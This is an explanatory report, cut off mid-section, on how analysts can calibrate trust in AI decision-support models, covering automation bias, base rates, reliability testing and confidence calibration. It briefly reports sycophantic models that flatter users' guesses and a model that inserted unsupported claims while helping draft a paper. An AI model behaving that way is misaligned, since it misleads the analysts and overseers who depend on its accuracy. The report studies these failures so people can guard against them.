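# Human oversight and appropriate trust when analysts use AI decision-support models

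## What analysts use models for, and what appropriate trust means

An analyst turns incomplete information into a judgement that other people act on. An intelligence analyst may judge whether a state is preparing an attack, a security analyst may judge whether an odd login belongs to an intruder, and a fraud investigator may decide whether to freeze an account. Many of them now work with a decision-support model, an AI system whose output (a flag, score, summary or draft) informs a decision that a person still makes and answers for. Human oversight means that responsible people can understand, check and override such a system, and can stop its use. This oversight is of little use if the analyst cannot tell which outputs to rely on.

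Researchers studied this problem well before language models existed, starting with autopilots, alarms and factory controls. Much of the evidence still comes from those systems or from laboratory studies with students, and it applies to intelligence work only by analogy.

### From question to finished judgement

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes British intelligence work as a cycle of four functions. Tasking sets out what the government needs to know. The agencies collect material, and analysts in the assessment bodies weigh it against everything else available on the subject, judging how good each source is, what is missing and how likely the conclusion is. Dissemination delivers the finished product to decision-makers. In practice all four go on at once. British analysts convey uncertainty through set scales such as the Probability Yardstick.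 This care follows Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons, which found that several key judgements had not reflected the limits of the evidence behind them.

Models can help with collection or analysis. During collection, they translate, pick out speakers and objects, and sort bulk material so that people read only a small part of it. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, gives the example of software that learns a computer network's normal activity and flags departures from it, which may indicate an intruder. Fraud models score payments in a similar way. During analysis, a model can summarise reports or draft a paragraph of the assessment itself.

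Military targeting illustrates how much work AI can take over. The Maven Smart System combines computer vision with data from many sources to identify targets. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report that twenty people using it in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff in the Iraq war.

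Oversight depends partly on the stage at which analysts use a model. An analyst can read a poor draft and challenge it, but a mistranslation looks like evidence, and the analyst never sees a message that a sorting model has ranked too low. Hughes and colleagues warn of repeatedly searching one haystack while the needle lies in another. In their account, the body that produces the assessment is still responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of the methods behind it.

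### Classifiers and language models

Most of the older aids are classifiers. A classifier puts each input into one of a fixed set of categories (fraudulent or legitimate, tank or truck) and usually attaches a confidence score, a number for how certain the output is. Because the task never changes, an organisation can run the classifier on a few thousand past cases with known answers and count the hits, misses and false alarms. These counts go out of date, but the organisation can repeat them. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data diverged from the training data.

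A language model can produce fluent text for almost any task. An analyst may use the same model to translate an intercept, summarize forty reports, and suggest why a general lost his post. This range makes the model useful, but it also makes appropriate trust hard to reach, because no single error rate covers every task. An analyst who has checked a model's translations for a year still knows very little about how well it judges the politics behind a general's dismissal.

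The wording of a model's output is also a poor guide to its accuracy. A classifier may give a doubtful case a score of 0.55, but a language model's wrong paragraph can read as smoothly as a correct one. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. A language model can also give a percentage for its confidence, but someone has to test whether that percentage tracks its accuracy on each kind of task.

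Readers also respond to tone. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, from which much later work takes its definitions, describes research on how software phrases its advice. Dominant users tended to prefer "You should definitely do this" and submissive users tended to prefer "Perhaps you should do this", preferences that have nothing to do with whether the advice was right.

A flag is either right or wrong, but a one-page summary may contain thirty claims, twenty-nine of them sound, drawn from sources of very different quality. An analyst who can only accept or reject the whole page must either accept the unsound claim or lose the sound ones. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues hold that language models for analysts must cite their sources accurately, so that people can verify the information. They add that an analyst who frames a question badly may get an irrelevant answer,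 and will notice only if they know the subject better than the model does. Analysts will find this harder as models improve.

The language model may well still be more accurate than the classifier at the classifier's own task. The difficulty is knowing how far to rely on it for a particular question.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, a belief or an act. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance and trustworthiness. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which here means how far the analyst acts on the model's output. Trustworthiness is what the system can actually do.

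One account, drawn from social psychology, places trust in a chain. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because other factors also matter, such as workload, self-confidence, and the time and effort needed to use the system.

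Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's real capability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add two further measures because a good match on average is not enough. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its capability at a particular moment.

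A translation model might get 95 of every 100 messages right in a country's standard language and 60 of every 100 in a mountain dialect. If the two kinds of message are equally common, an analyst who expects 78 of every 100 to be right for both kinds is almost exactly correct overall. But she checks the standard messages more than necessary and the dialect messages far too little.

Lee and See sort the possible grounds for trust into performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. When a model fails for the first time, an analyst who knows only its track record cannot tell whether the failure was a fluke or something the design made likely.

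Calibration has a limit that matters for intelligence work. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that it presupposes a right answer to check the output against and a question that stays fixed while the person decides. Decision theorists call such problems "small-world". Whether a photograph shows a missile launcher is a small-world problem, but why the launcher moved last night may not be, since the answer may never come out and the analyst may be asking the wrong question. Classifiers mostly handle small-world problems because their builders need examples with known answers. Language models accept both kinds of question, and the form of their replies doesn't show which kind they are answering. Benk and Sokol object that researchers have applied calibration to problems without asking whether its assumptions hold, though they do not call trust irrelevant.

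### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The terms for failures of reliance are older still. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse, now called under-reliance, is neglecting automation that would have helped.

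False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignored the base rate, meaning how common the thing to detect is. Suppose 10 payments in 10,000 are fraudulent, and a model catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest payments. It raises about 100 false alarms, so roughly one flag in twelve is right. An investigator who stops reading the flags is reacting to the fact that most of them are wrong, but she will also miss the nine frauds the model caught.

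Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate functions without due regard for the effects on the people who remain, whose duties become whatever the machine doesn't do. For example, an office might give one analyst four hundred alerts an hour to approve. Parasuraman and Riley observe that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, which is a reason to be careful before blaming the person using the system.

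### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It produces errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) also distinguishes weak from strong automation bias, which matters for blame. In the weak form, the user never consults contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, the user knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway.

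In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that shows both kinds of error. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

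Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Yet they estimated the aid's reliability at about 81 per cent, when the true figure was 94. They trusted the aid less than its capability warranted, but still relied on it in the cases where they should not have. Simply lowering their trust further does not look like a promising solution.

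Students with the aid still did better overall, handling an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it. These were undergraduates who also had to operate a joystick. An analyst with time to spare is better able to check the aid than they were, but one with a full alert queue may not be.

Outside the laboratory too, people can rely heavily on a tool they trust little if they have no alternative. An analyst who cannot read Pashto may think poorly of the translation model and still use it for every message. It is just as common for people to trust a tool but not use it. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or for whom the effort outweighs the benefit. An analyst may think highly of a search tool but not use it for months because it is on another network and needs a second login.

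Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when the machine has a better record than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested one cause of it in five studies. In the first, 361 participants played the part of admissions officers and used business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time, some made forecasts themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on their own next ten forecasts or on the model's.

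The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. Participants who had seen it perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. This is a problem for an office that introduces a model, because analysts need experience with its errors to calibrate their trust, but that experience on its own can also lead them to reject the model.

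People prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment, according to a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, summarised by MIT Sloan. Aversion to algorithms can also cause harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. They add that automation bias and algorithm aversion are not simple opposites, since a person can be free of both.

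### Why more trust is the wrong aim

Suppose a model sorts 100 reports into relevant and irrelevant and gets 90 right. An analyst who accepts every sorting also gets 90 right. A second analyst reads more critically, reverses six of the ten wrong sortings and three of the right ones, and ends with 93. A third, warned at length about AI errors, catches the same six but reverses twelve correct sortings and ends with 84. A campaign to raise trust would help the third analyst but bring the second's score down towards 90, while a campaign to lower trust would lead analysts to reverse more correct sortings. The second analyst did best because she was better at telling good outputs from bad ones, a skill that an analyst's general level of trust does not measure.

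Appropriate reliance means using a model's output when it improves the decision and setting it aside when it does not. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that high agreement with an accurate system is not evidence of appropriate reliance, since the user may merely be complying. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, but 20 of those used novices as participants, so they provide limited evidence of how working analysts behave.

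An organisation that gives its analysts a model has three questions to settle. The first is how to match trust to the model's actual reliability on each task. The second is whether analysts should treat the model as an instrument with known error rates or as a colleague whose opinions they hear and dispute. The third is how much an analyst must see of how an output was produced, including its provenance, the record of the sources, data and processing steps behind it. More disclosure does not necessarily help. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Conti (2026) reviews evidence that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to make their decisions more accurate.

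## Finding out how far a model can be relied on

An office cannot know how far to trust a model until someone has measured its reliability on the office's own work. A developer's published score comes from different questions and data, so it is at best a reason to start testing. The arithmetic of a test is simple, and most of the effort goes into choosing the cases and establishing the right answers.

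### Building the test

The office should define the task narrowly enough that somebody can mark each output right or wrong, for example "flags vessels whose declared cargo does not match their draught and route" rather than "helps with shipping analysis". It should also decide what counts as an error before anyone sees the results, because it is tempting to excuse near misses afterwards.

Test cases should come from the analysts' own past work, with the irrelevant material left in. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) measured how much that material matters. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, wrote 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents and gave them to one leading model from each of six laboratories. The models were tested with only the relevant documents in the folder and with the whole collection. All six were less accurate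 with the whole collection, by 4 to 18 percentage points. An office that tests on hand-picked documents will therefore overestimate how well the model will do in daily work.

Evaluators also have to check the answer key. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on web research and simulated airline customer service. They dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. The models' confidence looked better calibrated on the remaining 26, since the faulty key had marked some confident correct answers as wrong. Sánchez's automatic marking could similarly reject "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". In intelligence work the key may be an old assessment that nobody confirmed, in which case a model's high score shows only that its answers match the office's earlier judgement.

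A single accuracy figure counts all errors equally, even though some do more harm than others, so the test should record each type separately. For a classifier, these are misses and false alarms. For a summary, they might be omissions, claims credited to the wrong source, invented claims, and changes in certainty, such as a "possibly" in the report that becomes "is" in the summary. An omission may be acceptable in a summary used to sort the morning's reports, but the same omission in a draft assessment could change the judgement.

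The office should then break the results down by language, region, type of source and difficulty. In Sánchez's test with the whole collection, the six models got 92 to 100 per cent of questions right when the answer took two linked look-ups, but only 38 to 71 per cent when it took five. Analysts should not assume, though, that questions they find harder are also harder for a model. In a separate chart-reading quiz, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 68 per cent of one-step questions correctly and 93 per cent of two-step questions.

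These results apply only to one version of the model, one set of instructions and one kind of data. If any of these changes, the office has to run the test again, but it may not notice the change. *Ask Again* (2026) sent repeated identical queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and checked which model label came back. The label changed partway through 101 of 1,200 sets of queries, nearly all of them on Gemini, and Perplexity gave no label. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns that results may shift over time even with the same model snapshot, settings and prompt. Spreading a test over several days takes little extra work and guards against such shifts.

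### What a flag is worth when the target is rare

Suppose 10,000 ships pass through a strait in a month and 20 of them carry illicit cargo. A model flags 90 per cent of the illicit ships and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,980. It produces 18 correct flags and 499 false ones, so about 3.5 per cent of its 517 flags are correct.

The general rule uses the detection rate *d*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *b*, the share of ships that really carry illicit cargo:

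share of flags that are right = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

This model is still useful. It narrows 10,000 ships to 517, including 18 of the 20 that carry illicit cargo, so a flagged ship is about 17 times as likely to carry illicit cargo as a ship picked at random. That is a good reason to check the ship's papers, but not to board it without other evidence.

A lower false-alarm rate changes the picture quickly:

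| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 64% |

Improving detection does much less to make flags reliable than reducing false alarms does. If the model caught all 20 illicit ships and still wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, a flag would be right 3.9 per cent of the time. In practice the detection and false-alarm rates usually move together, because the easiest way to cut false alarms is to require stronger signs before flagging, which makes the model miss more illicit ships. A stricter setting might give 100 false flags but catch only 12 illicit ships. Whether that is an improvement depends on the cost of an inspection and the harm from a missed cargo, which the office has to weigh for itself.

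Overall accuracy is close to useless here, because the model classifies 95 per cent of ships correctly, while a model that never flagged anything would classify 99.8 per cent correctly.

The make-up of the test set can mislead just as badly. Illicit ships are rare, so a developer may test the model on 500 illicit and 500 honest ones. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, the model would produce 450 true flags and 25 false ones, and the developer could truthfully report that 95 per cent of the model's flags were correct. The two rates may hold in the strait if the ships there are similar, but the office must recalculate the share of correct flags with its own base rate, because that share depends on how common illicit ships are.

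Often nobody knows the base rate, since undetected smugglers don't appear in the records, so it is better to calculate the share of correct flags for a range of base rates than for just one. If the strait had 200 illicit ships a month, about 27 per cent of flags would be right, and if it had five, less than 1 per cent would be.

### How much a small test can prove

A model that makes no errors in 100 test cases may still have an error rate of about 3 per cent. If it did, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5 per cent, the level at which statisticians conventionally stop treating a rate as plausible. As a rule of thumb, after *n* cases without an error the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*. Sánchez applies the same caution to the automatic marking. A human reviewer found nothing wrong with 25 answers that the automatic marking had accepted,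 but up to roughly 13 per cent of its acceptances could still be wrong.

An office would therefore need to check about 3,000 honest ships without a single false flag to establish the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 0.1 per cent. The detection rate is even harder to estimate because there are so few illicit ships. If a model detects 18 of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. An office can add cases from earlier years, but smugglers may have changed their methods since.

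Breaking results down by subgroup shrinks the samples further. A hundred messages spread evenly over five dialects leave 20 for each, and a model that makes no errors on 20 messages could still have a true error rate of about 14 per cent. Repeating questions does not make up the shortfall, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Sánchez's 41 questions, each run three times, gave about 123 answers per model in each condition, but these are less informative than answers to 123 different questions. All these limits also assume that the cases are a random sample of future work, so they do not hold for cases that somebody remembered because they were interesting.

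### Whether a confidence score means what it seems to

A confidence score is calibrated if the stated figure matches the observed frequency, so that about 80 of every 100 outputs marked "80 per cent" turn out right. To check this, the office groups outputs by stated confidence and counts the correct ones in each group. Sánchez did so for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. These are the results with the whole document collection:

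| Model | Confidence band | Answers | Average stated confidence | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0–59 | 6 | 43% | 17% |
| Fable 5 | 60–79 | 5 | 72% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | 80–89 | 26 | 85% | 65% |
| Fable 5 | 90–100 | 81 | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 60–79 | 2 | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 80–89 | 3 | 86% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 90–100 | 118 | 98% | 81% |

GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly every answer a confidence score in the top band and was right about four times in five. Fable 5's accuracy in that band was closer to its stated confidence, and its scores were more spread out, but its lower bands hold too few answers to support firm conclusions. For example, it got five out of five right at 72 per cent confidence, which is too small a sample to show that it is underconfident there. The marking faults also make the models look more overconfident than they are. Across all six models,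 72 per cent of the wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more, and a provisional re-marking reduced that to about 50 per cent, which is still high.

The Brier score puts the comparison into one number. It is the average, over all outputs, of the squared difference between the stated probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the result, which is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. For an output given 90 per cent, the squared difference is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident errors raise the score most.

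ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models this way on 200 four-option questions. Someone who guessed blindly and honestly stated 25 per cent each time would score 0.1875. The models ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five of them did worse than the blind guesser. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The paper stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but those two models both score 0.103 to three decimals, so the difference is tiny. The volunteer makes the point better, with 70.5 per cent of answers right against 82.7 per cent for the most accurate model and almost the same Brier score.

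Calibration alone does not make a score useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model which always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but gives right and wrong answers the same score. For example, two models might each get 80 of 100 questions right. The first states 80 per cent confidence every time. The second states 95 per cent on 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20 per cent on the other 20, of which four are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's scores show an analyst which 20 answers to check. Its Brier score is also better, at 0.07 against 0.16 for the first.

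The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, called discrimination, has improved less than calibration. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models, up to those of mid-2026, were clearly better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks. It did not improve on the web research tasks, which are closer to an analyst's work, and some of the newest models were worse.

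A language model's stated confidence is itself generated text, which is one reason for caution. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. That paper argues for a rival kind of model, however, and the best results in *ConfidenceBench* show that stated confidence can be informative. An office can also use its own test to correct a biased score, for instance by reading GPT-5.6-sol's "98" as roughly 81 on that kind of question, but no such correction helps if right and wrong answers carry the same number. Dreslin and Baweja (2025) note in *Yes, No, Maybe So* that it is still unclear what analysts do with these figures.

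### Rewording, repetition and invention

A language model needs some tests that a classifier doesn't, because its output can change with the phrasing of a question or from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues gave models five paraphrases of each task, along the lines of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Rewording hurt some models' performance much more than others', and the newest models handled it only modestly better. The same models coped well when the researchers deliberately broke their tools. An office can copy the method by having several analysts write each test question in their own words.

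To measure repeatability, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the provider allowed it. They took the share of successful runs, *p*, for each task and averaged (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. All 15 models scored low. The formula is harsh on a model that succeeds four times in five, but an analyst who asks only once cannot tell whether her answer came from a failed run.

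How consistently a model repeats its answers seems to depend heavily on how much freedom the task leaves it. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) put 1,273 questions to 13 models three times, and each model chose the same option on all three runs for between 92.3 and 100 per cent of the questions. Models can still differ in consistency when the options are fixed. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave nearly identical answers over ten runs, with an agreement score of about 0.97 or higher, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one survey question and 0.77 on another.

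Lists and free text vary more. In *Ask Again*, the lists ChatGPT gave to repeated questions had an average similarity of about 0.95, compared with 0.69 for Gemini, where 1 means the same items in the same order. Most of the repeats came within minutes, and the time between two answers did not affect their similarity. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran the same 44 questions on one scientific paper eight times, using a DeepSeek model. Answers about the paper's data and sources were more alike than answers explaining the paper's reasoning. The study measured similarity of text, so some of the variation is only wording. Still, an office should expect steadier answers to "which ships does this report name?" than to "why did the fleet turn back?"

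A model that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which tested models on project-management exam questions, found very little variation between runs but warned that a model can still misread the same restrictive wording every time. Similarly, a translation model that always mistranslates one dialect word would pass a repeatability test.

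Invented facts need to be counted differently. While Sánchez was preparing the paper with help from Fable 5, the model produced accurate tables from the results files but also made three unsupported claims about the study, including that the study had no test of longer chains of look-ups. The tone was the same throughout, and Sánchez found the errors only by challenging inconsistencies and going back to the documents. One incident can't establish a rate, but it shows why a test should mark every claim in an output separately, since a reader who checked only the numbers would have accepted the whole answer. The office can then report unsupported claims per 100 claims, by type of task.

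The test should also include questions that the documents cannot answer. *ConfidenceBench* has 50 such questions, including one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and the better models mostly gave their confidence as 25 per cent, which is correct for a guess among four options. No model declined to answer in Sánchez's test, but the instructions demanded an answer and gave no credit for declining. An office that wants to know whether a model will decline when it lacks the answer has to allow that response. Practitioners discuss repeatability and invention too, as two CIA veterans do in the Intel at the Edge podcast *Is AI Actually Useful for Intelligence Analysis*.

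### What moves analysts' trust in practice

Intelligence professionals mostly base their trust in AI tools on something other than testing. Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper, two human-factors researchers, interviewed people in US intelligence work about incidents that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool. Their early report on this work, *Trustable AI*, covers nine stories from naval intelligence, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. The researchers noted which of about a dozen factors appeared in each story. Being able to understand the tool's output was a factor in eight stories, and the tool's usefulness in six. Errors or false alarms appeared in three of the five stories about losing trust, and a colleague's endorsement in two of the four about gaining it.

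A junior watchstander on an aircraft carrier off Virginia once reported a dangerous aircraft that could not have been there, and the ship nearly went to general quarters. The watchstander did not know that the system was set to classify each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The officer in charge lost trust in the watchstander and the whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to regain it. Counting false alarms in home waters would have revealed the setting before the deployment.

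The full study, published later as *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022), again found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors. Most incidents involved at least two factors. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) re-examined the 30 incidents and found 27 cases in which other people's dealings with the tool had changed the analyst's trust. In ten of these cases, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped develop the tool; in seven, on the quality of the data people had fed into it; and in four, on whether someone who was not using the tool had confirmed or contradicted its output.

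These grounds vary in how closely they track measured performance, and worry about training data tracks it well. One participant said that the model had learned from labels made by analysts of uneven skill, who could not answer "I don't know", and that there was no established truth to check the labels against. Accuracy measured against such labels would mean little, so the loss of trust was reasonable.

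Independent confirmation comes closest to a test, but analysts usually get it for one output at a time. In the ship example, they could confirm all 18 true flags and still not learn about the two ships the model missed. A colleague's endorsement is weaker evidence, because the colleague may have used the tool for another task and will know only about the errors that somebody noticed.

Errors and false alarms do reflect performance, but people can draw the wrong lesson from them and abandon a useful model, like the fraud investigator who stops reading its flags. A signals collector in the naval interviews instead kept using a tool to point out signals that a person might miss, but discounted its opinion of what they were. Users can also learn to allow for a constant fault. *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (Dorton and Stanley,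 2024) quotes a user who had gained confidence because the algorithm "consistently gives results that are imperfect".

Understanding a tool helps users judge how far to rely on it when they learn where it will fail. But it can also just make them feel better about the tool. In a National Intelligence University study (2023), experienced professionals said they relied more on recommendations that came with more explanation, but their decisions showed no such increase.

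The interviews do not show whether anyone's trust was justified, because the researchers did not measure the tools' accuracy. Participants also chose which incidents to describe and probably chose dramatic ones, so the interviews are less likely to include tools that worked without trouble for years or failures that no one noticed.

### When nobody learns the answer

Testing a model's reliability requires known correct answers, but many intelligence judgements are never confirmed or refuted. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) makes a distinction similar to Benk and Sokol's. He accepts reliability testing for models that identify vehicles, but not for plans, predictions and assessments of enemy intent, because a plan may fail despite being the best available or succeed despite resting on a spurious pattern. He would instead assess whether the people and machines together pick up relevant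 information, produce plausible explanations and revise them as events unfold.

An office can observe whether judgements are revised in the light of events. Plausibility is a weak standard for a language model, because its wrong answers also tend to be plausible. An office can test more of the work than Pfaff's division suggests, because a judgement about intent usually rests on smaller, checkable claims. If a model concludes that a state is preparing an attack, an analyst can check whether the cited reports exist, whether the units were where the draft places them, and whether the draft left out a report that pointed the other way. The office can score those parts and record the conclusion as unresolved, but it should never count a judgement as correct merely because nothing has contradicted it.

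Some judgements imply near-term events that analysts can check. "The general has lost influence" is hard to score, but the model can give a probability that he will miss next month's parade. After enough such forecasts, the office can calculate a Brier score for the model. That score measures accuracy only on short-range forecasts of visible events, so the office would be guessing if it assumed the model was equally accurate about the general's influence.

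Old cases whose truth came out later are another source, but the outcome may be in a language model's training data. Cases whose outcome became known only after the model was trained are safer. If there are none, experts can grade the model's drafts alongside human drafts without knowing which is which. Their grades measure how well a draft is argued, and a well-argued assessment can still be false. Agreement from another model is weaker evidence than it seems. Sánchez found that models from six laboratories tended to fail on the same questions, although the strength of that tendency depended on how the answers were marked.

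If inspectors board only the ships the model flags, the office learns about the model's false alarms but not its misses. Boarding unflagged ships at random helps only a little. With two illicit ships among 9,483 unflagged ones, 300 random inspections would find neither about 94 per cent of the time, and finding none would not rule out about 95 missed ships. The office can learn more by starting with smugglers discovered some other way, such as through a tip or an accident in port, and checking whether the model had flagged them.

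## Treating the model as an instrument or as a colleague with opinions

An office that has tested a model must still decide whether analysts should treat its outputs as instrument readings or as a colleague's opinions. How much weight a reading deserves depends on the instrument's track record, while analysts can argue with a colleague's opinion, learn from it and sometimes defer to it.

The CIA publicly describes AI as a colleague. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" for the agency's analysts and said that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, the software will flag trends, help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the profession's rules for sourcing and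 argument. Ellis promised that it "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but drafting key judgements is part of the thinking, because they are the conclusions readers take away.

Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, reporting that nobody was involved in the writing and that the AI coworkers will be in every analytic platform within two years. Neither outlet reports who chose the question and sources or who read the text before it went out, so it is unclear how much the AI did alone. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, defends the pace of adoption. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes him as saying that no approach to new technology is risk-free.

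### Why a reading is safer than an opinion

A pilot relies on a fuel gauge because engineers have compared such gauges with the fuel actually in the tank, and she relies on it less in a steep turn, where she knows it misreads. Suppose an image model mislabels missile launchers more often through haze. An analyst who treats its label as an instrument reading checks the weather, while one who treats it as an opinion is more likely to ask the model whether it is sure. A language model will answer that question fluently whether or not there is haze.

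Treating the model's output as an opinion also encourages compromise. If an analyst puts the chance of an attack this month at 20 per cent and a respected colleague puts it at 60, she may well settle on 40. That makes sense when both estimates are about equally good and rest on different evidence. But suppose the 60 comes from a model, and the office's own tests show that events the model puts at 60 per cent happen about 25 per cent of the time. Then the analyst has almost no reason to change her estimate, and even less if the model's estimate is based on the same reports she has read.

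Some people defer to the model rather than compromise with it. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results, and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". The finding is about language models in general, so dropping the word "colleague" would not stop this behaviour, but a label that encourages deference is unlikely to help.

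A model's stated view is also less stable than a colleague's. One analyst might ask whether some troop movements look like preparation for an attack, while another with the same reports asks whether they look like a routine exercise. A sycophantic model, whose answers lean towards what the user seems to want, may agree with both. People would soon stop consulting a colleague who did that, but the analysts may not notice the model doing it because neither sees the other's conversation.

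Sycophancy can mislead even when every statement is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths of Princeton had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule about number sequences while an AI model gave them feedback. An unmodified model suppressed discovery and inflated people's confidence about as much as a model told to be sycophantic. When the feedback came from an unbiased sample, people found the rule about five times as often. This is because examples chosen to fit a person's current guess make them more confident in it without bringing them closer to the truth. An analyst who suspects a military exercise and asks a model for reporting on it may get ten accurate reports about the exercise and miss three about field hospitals that might challenge that guess.

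Using a model also raises the question of who is accountable for mistakes. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing as Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers cannot attend a foreign government's deliberations, so they delegate some of the work of observing and interpreting to an intelligence service. That arrangement is tolerable because a minister can summon the people who were wrong, ask what they were thinking and stop relying on them. An analyst can question a model too, but being wrong has no consequences for the model.

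Companies that give AI agents job titles run into the same difficulty. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, quote a manager who conceded, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI", but still blamed the technology rather than the human. They call this an accountability wedge, a gap between who people feel is responsible and who the organisation can hold responsible. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports from the same research that when an agent named Kevin gets something wrong at one firm, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

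### What managers did with an "AI employee's" drafts

Wiles and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether the label changes how carefully people check. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, 23 per cent of whom reported that their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation chart or something similar. About a week later, 857 of those surveyed took part in the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check.

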